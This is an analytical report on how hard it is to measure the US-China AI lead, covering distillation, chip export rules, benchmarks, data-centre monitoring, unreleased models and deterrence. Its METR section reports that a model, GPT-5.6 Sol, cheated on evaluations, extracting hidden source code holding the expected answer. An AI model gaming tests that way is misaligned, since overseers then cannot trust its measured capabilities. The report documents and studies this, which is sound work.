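The measured lag is only about half of 13 months, and the Institute for Progress attributes the difference, about 6.5 months, to adversarial distillation. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, defines this as large-scale, unauthorised extraction of an American model's abilities for a foreign adversary. A company asks an American model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million such exchanges, although several Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. The evidence that distillation accounts for the 6.5 months is thin, and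 Chinese efficiency could explain some of the difference. ChinaTalk doubts the efficiency explanation, since companies with more chips can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries spread to American companies too.

Even two measures based on the same scores can differ. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months but also by an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's level, and the gap in points measures how far the leader has advanced since. The two diverge when the leader advances in jumps. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 had matched an American model only 3.4 months older, but the best American model was already 9 points above it.

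Percentages are less useful still, because they depend on how many easy tests an index includes. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6 per cent in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 9 October the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, a shortfall of 28 per cent. China had not fallen that far behind in seven weeks. The new scores came from a different index, which had just changed its tests.

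Revenue understates the use of cheap AI models, much as market exchange rates understate the output of a country with low prices. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, yet Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have all adopted Chinese models. El Financiero reports that Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, moved most of its work to a Chinese model and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. The switch therefore added only a tenth as much to Chinese revenue as it took from American revenue.

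### Chip controls loosened and tightened

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2026 it allowed sales of some leading chips, provided that the US Treasury received a 25 per cent cut, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. Supporters and opponents of the controls could both cite DeepSeek. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concluded that even effective controls could not stop China from building models near the frontier, which weakens the case for the controls. Supporters could respond that DeepSeek's own chief executive complained about chips.

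On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The threshold is the computing power of about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where Washington sees a high risk of diversion.

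If rented capacity was a quarter of China's total and the rule removed all of it, the formula above would add only about 1.3 months to the expected American lead. Companies that rent heavily would lose much more than the average. Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models because it has fewer chips.

Estimates of the lag stayed between about four and eight months while Washington both loosened and tightened its controls, so they do not explain these changes in policy. The November rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal linked to Megaspeed, a data-centre company suspected of diverting chips to China, and this probably affected the rule's timing more than any new measurement of the lag did.

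### Whether a pause would let China catch up

People have invoked the lag most clearly in the argument about slowing AI development. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies, instead argued in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could turn a narrow lead into a commanding one.

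ChinaTalk argues that a slowdown would shrink the lead less than Sacks implies, because Chinese companies follow American ones so closely. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait another six months to learn from it. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more. By the formula above, halving American computing power would eventually reduce the expected lead by about three months, or half of the present lag. ChinaTalk accepts that such limits would shrink the lead but thinks American companies would probably stay ahead.

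Delaying American releases would do much to slow China if distillation is worth 6.5 months, but if Chinese companies would have made most of their progress anyway, they would close the gap while the Americans waited. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for what companies have not yet released, but describes that as a personal estimate.

The missile gap began with a belief that America was behind, whereas almost everyone in the debate over AI believes it is ahead. A short lead can still be alarming, and people who want to move fast have a reason to describe it as fragile. People who favour a slowdown have a reason to describe it as secure. They include 80,000 Hours and, since a series of incidents with its own models, Anthropic.

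### Chinese assessments and the AI dialogue

Chinese state media stress how quickly the gap is closing. People who build the models have been more cautious. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years. Like DeepSeek's chief executive, he had a reason to stress the chip shortage, because Chinese companies want more chips.

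Xi Jinping has said little in public about who leads. In July 2026 he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and encouraged other countries to use open-source models, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Promoting open models makes sense for a country whose models are slightly worse but cheaper, though it would also suit a country that expected to lead. In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States was the world leader in "superintelligence", his preferred term for AI, and that he would not accept global regulation of it.

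The two governments nevertheless held their first discussion of AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

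Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the dialogue was meant partly to prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could narrow disagreements like the one between CAISI and DeepSeek over V4 Pro. Neither government has publicly promised to disclose its companies' unreleased models or how many chips they have. China would have particular reason to refuse a count of its chips, because Washington would learn how many had been smuggled.

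## Why AI capability is hard to measure from outside

Outsiders can photograph a rival's data centres and trace many of its chip shipments, but they cannot see a company's algorithms, the trained parameters (or weights) of its unreleased models, or how its staff use those models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". That is true of the software, but the hardware is probably easier to count than Soviet missiles were before 1961.

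### Data centres and chips

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the biggest sites by the electrical power available to their computers. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports and social media, then studies satellite images, building permits and sometimes thermal images. In November 2026 the largest was Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 used by the city of San Diego.

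When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it bases the estimate on the cooling equipment visible outside. It reports that about 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for New Carlisle would mean a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. By comparison, the American estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers in June 1961 was more than ten times too high.

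The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Analysts judged that a building was running when satellite images showed the coloured streaks left by the moving blades of its cooling fans and, in one case, cars parked in front. From these signs they estimated that the site grew from 42 megawatts in June 2025 to 170 in August 2026, about a sixth of New Carlisle's power. To forecast the next building's computing power, Epoch AI started with the building's reported capacity of 100,000 chips and assumed that about 76 per cent of the racks would be full, as in the surrounding area. CIA analysts made the same kind of assumption about Soviet factories, with much less evidence.

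This picture has two large gaps. First, it leaves out many sites. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the sites it tracked held only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. It has probably found nearly all the largest sites, but small ones are harder to spot and together hold substantial capacity. Second, a site's power capacity does not show how its computers are used. They may run below the site's limit, or serve customers instead of training a new model.

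Chip supply provides a separate check, because a shortage of one component can limit total production. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Analysts can set such a limit without finding every chip, though it doesn't cover the Nvidia chips that reach China. A Chinese chip may also do less useful work than an American one with the same rated speed, because its software, according to Epoch AI, is unstable and poorly documented.

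### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI performance a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It matters as much as the number of chips, and outsiders usually learn about it only after a company releases a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it improves. They first combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests into a single capability score C for each of 179 models, then related it to F, the computation used in training:

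C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation a developer needs to reach the same score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at 0.297, so the computation needed fell about sixfold a year.

The estimate of k, the annual rate of improvement, is weak because it rests on only three families of Meta's Llama models. Few developers publish the training computation for several models made in the same way. Taken separately, the three families gave annual improvements of about 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range was 1 to 50. Using the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raised the central estimate to 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Earlier work by Epoch AI had put the rate at about 3.

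These differences compound. The table shows how much more the same hardware would be worth if it stayed in place while the algorithms improved.

| Annual improvement | Value after one year | Value after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× |
| 3 times | 3× | 9× |
| 6 times | 6× | 36× |
| 9 times | 9× | 81× |
| 50 times | 50× | 2,500× |

An analyst who counted a rival's chips perfectly but assumed a threefold improvement each year when the true rate was sixfold would be off by a factor of four after two years. Using the Institute for Progress's conversion from computing power to months, that is an error of about six and a half months, as large as most estimates of China's entire lag.

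A comparison between two countries is less uncertain than this, however, because they share much of the improvement. If American and Chinese developers read the same papers and adopt the same methods, an error in the shared rate of improvement changes both estimates by the same proportion and does not affect the ratio between them. An improvement that one side keeps secret would distort the comparison. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments should watch for new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data, as well as for chips and data centres. A model's weights are a computer file and easy to move, so a country could also steal a rival's model without building anything that a satellite could photograph.

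DeepSeek's efficiency surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, according to The Cipher Brief, which covers national security. But the Chinese press had been publishing detailed profiles of the company since 2023. Intelligence agencies apparently had the evidence but did not give a clear warning.

### Tests that give several answers

Analysts who can test the finished model don't need to estimate efficiency. But even organisations that work with the developer can get very different results from the same model.

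METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

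| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, the gap is about 18 months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours Sol would be about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the company's Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

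METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other models, based partly on test scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend. This was probably the most reasonable conclusion available, but an analyst who relies on the trend will miss a sudden jump.

The second example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives OpenAI's next model a best score of 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its best score was 99.9 per cent in a set-up that also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. On the model's "low" reasoning setting, the gap was wider, at 17.5 against 98.0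 per cent.

ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard set-up compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. As with the index-number problem, neither figure is wrong. But a rival will use its model in whichever way works best, so an analyst who tests it only in a plain set-up may underestimate it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard set-up. In that set-up Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still a very large gain. Part of Sol's low score was also due to the set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that changing two settings tripled it.

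### Unreleased models

A company can use a model privately for months before selling it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that companies usually tell the public what a model can do around the time they release it, and may not test models as thoroughly when they keep them for internal use.

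Companies may start keeping more of their models private. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only 20 per cent expected a public release. One thought a company would train a large model and sell only smaller ones made from it, partly to stop competitors from copying the original. The researchers also saw pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks by employees and a habit of boasting. Twenty people are too few to support a forecast, but they understand the incentives better than most people do.

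Even governments may not know what AI systems their own companies have. A proposed American law would let regulators demand code and weights, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) objects that regulators would first have to know which company to investigate, and they would see no sign of a system used only inside a company. A foreign intelligence agency has the same problem and lacks the legal power to demand access.

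Companies publish some figures about their internal use of AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models, and nobody outside the company can repeat those ratings.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would be a poor guide to the speed of research. Suppose AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The research would take 74 per cent as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. To judge whether Anthropic was pulling ahead, a rival would need to know how long the remaining human work took, which the company has not published.

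### From test scores to military power

During the Cold War, an analyst who knew the number and accuracy of Soviet missiles could estimate how many American silos they would destroy. There is no similar formula for AI. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. A country with slightly worse models might gain more from them if its factories and armed forces adopted them faster.

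The largest claims concern nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat even methods designed by a far more intelligent machine. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI will give any country a decisive advantage, because the country would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. Testing today's models cannot settle this disagreement.

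Rivals may still treat a company's success as a gain for its government. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers, who consistently linked the work of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to American state power. The researchers could be right in the long run, since the Pentagon has signed contracts with four American AI companies. But perceived power can rise as soon as a company announces a result, well before any army can use it.

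### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

If a measure doubles every D months, an estimate that is t months old will be too low by a factor of:

2^(t/D)

Several recent estimates put the doubling time of METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI models can handle, at about four months. At that rate, a figure would be too low by a factor of 2.8 after six months and by a factor of eight after a year. An American National Intelligence Estimate can take more than six months to write. But a model that can handle tasks eight times as long does not make its owner's army eight times as strong, or even its programmers eight times as productive.

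The factor of eight also applies to an analyst who ignores the trend. One who knows the trend can update an old figure and will be wrong only if the pace has changed. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the doubling time fell from seven months to four in 2024. An analyst who kept using seven months would have been off by a factor of about 2.4 after a year.

Ho and colleagues also tested how soon an observer could notice that AI progress had sped up. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38 per cent of the cases where nothing had changed. Suppose the pace doubles in one period out of ten, and the method always catches it. Over 100 periods, it would give 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm only as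 a reason to investigate further. The method also needs test scores for the best models, which a secret project would not supply.

Hardware estimates age more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a year-old figure is too low by a factor of about 3.3. But according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, builders need nearly two years to turn empty land into a working site. Analysts can therefore see much of next year's capacity under construction, just as satellite photographs of unfinished missile bases allowed a good forecast in 1961, but they get no such notice of a new algorithm.

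The relative position of two countries can also be much steadier than either one's level, as China's fairly constant lag suggests.

### What a rival can buy, download and read

Outsiders can test many AI models directly, which Cold War analysts could not do with a Bison bomber. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it for as long as they like, and AI Frontiers, which is otherwise pessimistic, accepts that this helps American intelligence. Companies also sell access to closed models. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT, its own API, and the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. It does not sell to customers in China, but if Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba is true, a determined company can get around such restrictions.

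Researchers publish papers, move between companies and talk about their work. Companies advertise their best results because they need customers and investors. They may exaggerate, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, but customers can soon check claims about products on sale.

Outsiders probably know more about each country's released models than the CIA knew about any Soviet weapon in the 1950s. But a released model shows only the minimum a company can do, and the company's unreleased work may be months ahead. An analyst therefore starts from a minimum, the reverse of a worst-case estimate, and has to guess how much to add.

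Outside estimates of a rival's AI capability can be too high. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports evidence that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese progress in AI. It also reports that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had led the United States to build the atomic bomb less cautiously than it should have.

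### Uncertainty and preventive attack

Poor estimates are most worrying because they might lead one country to attack another's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would sabotage a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and hope the threat will deter such bids.

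For the threat to work, each government has to know when the other is getting close. AI Frontiers describes two possible mistakes. A government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. A government that fears the second mistake could end up making the first. If each side also suspects that the other is about to attack, both have a reason to strike early.

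MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* that governments have no clear line to enforce and could not monitor one if they did. A RAND researcher doubts that attacks would happen at all. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence on a rival's AI would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the theory in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

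Patell and Guest show that uncertainty can also make an attack less likely. A government that fears American AI may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the chances of these are p1, p2 and p3, and L is the loss the government would then suffer, it has a reason to attack only when:

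p1 × p2 × p3 × L > C

C is the expected harm to the attacker, including from retaliation. Suppose C is a tenth of L, so that attacking makes sense if the combined probability is above 10 per cent. A government that gives each of the three an even chance gets 12.5 per cent and attacks. One that puts each at 40 per cent gets 6.4 per cent and waits. No intelligence agency could reliably tell 40 per cent from 50, so two governments with the same evidence might reach opposite decisions.

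The model holds only if an attack would succeed and leaders calculate in this way, and both assumptions are doubtful. It also treats the three chances as independent, although a government that distrusts the United States may rate all of them high. Still, it suggests that vague evidence gives a cautious government a reason to wait and a frightened one a reason to assume the worst. Moltke firmly expected Russia to be ready by 1917. Nobody has a firm date for superintelligence, which makes it harder to argue that a particular year is the last chance to act. In July 2025 the CIA's deputy director told The Washington Times that it was "still unclear" when AI would match people at all mental tasks.

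### Proposals for verification

Most proposals for better information begin with chips, because they are physical objects and few companies make them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check a data centre's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. They could also use infrared images and the records of companies that supply specialised equipment. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would move AI chips into declared sites where inspectors could monitor them. According to the same paper, intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are.

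A developer could evade these checks by splitting its work among many small sites. Records of who has owned each chip and protection for whistleblowers would help, but evasion gets easier as algorithms improve. If a training run needs a 100-megawatt site today and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 17 megawatts next year and 3 the year after. A limit on the size of data centres would have to keep falling to have the same effect, and inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller buildings.

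Other proposals involve monitoring people and models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists outside evaluations, auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on what models can do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that agencies could watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov relied on a similar clue in 1942, when he suspected a secret American bomb project partly because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds spies and hacking as ways to learn about models a company keeps to itself. Public sources can also help, but *Signals in the Noise* (2026) concludes that they cannot replace intercepted communications, satellite images and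 data on energy use.

Outside evaluators get closer to the models than any of these methods, but usually on the developer's terms. OpenAI gave METR access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and to the model's written reasoning. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and press staff had to approve METR's report. METR says it did not change its conclusions. But it also says OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A foreign government would have even less reason to rely on it.

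The planned channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But each government would report only what it knew and chose to share, and only after something had gone wrong, so the reports would never cover a model that worked as intended.

Governments also have a reason to refuse closer inspection. An inspector or spy with full access to a secret model might be able to copy it, whereas a photograph of a Soviet missile base did not help the United States build a missile. METR tested Sol over an online connection without holding its weights, which avoids this danger. But a government that tested a rival's model this way would have to trust that the company had given it access to its best model.
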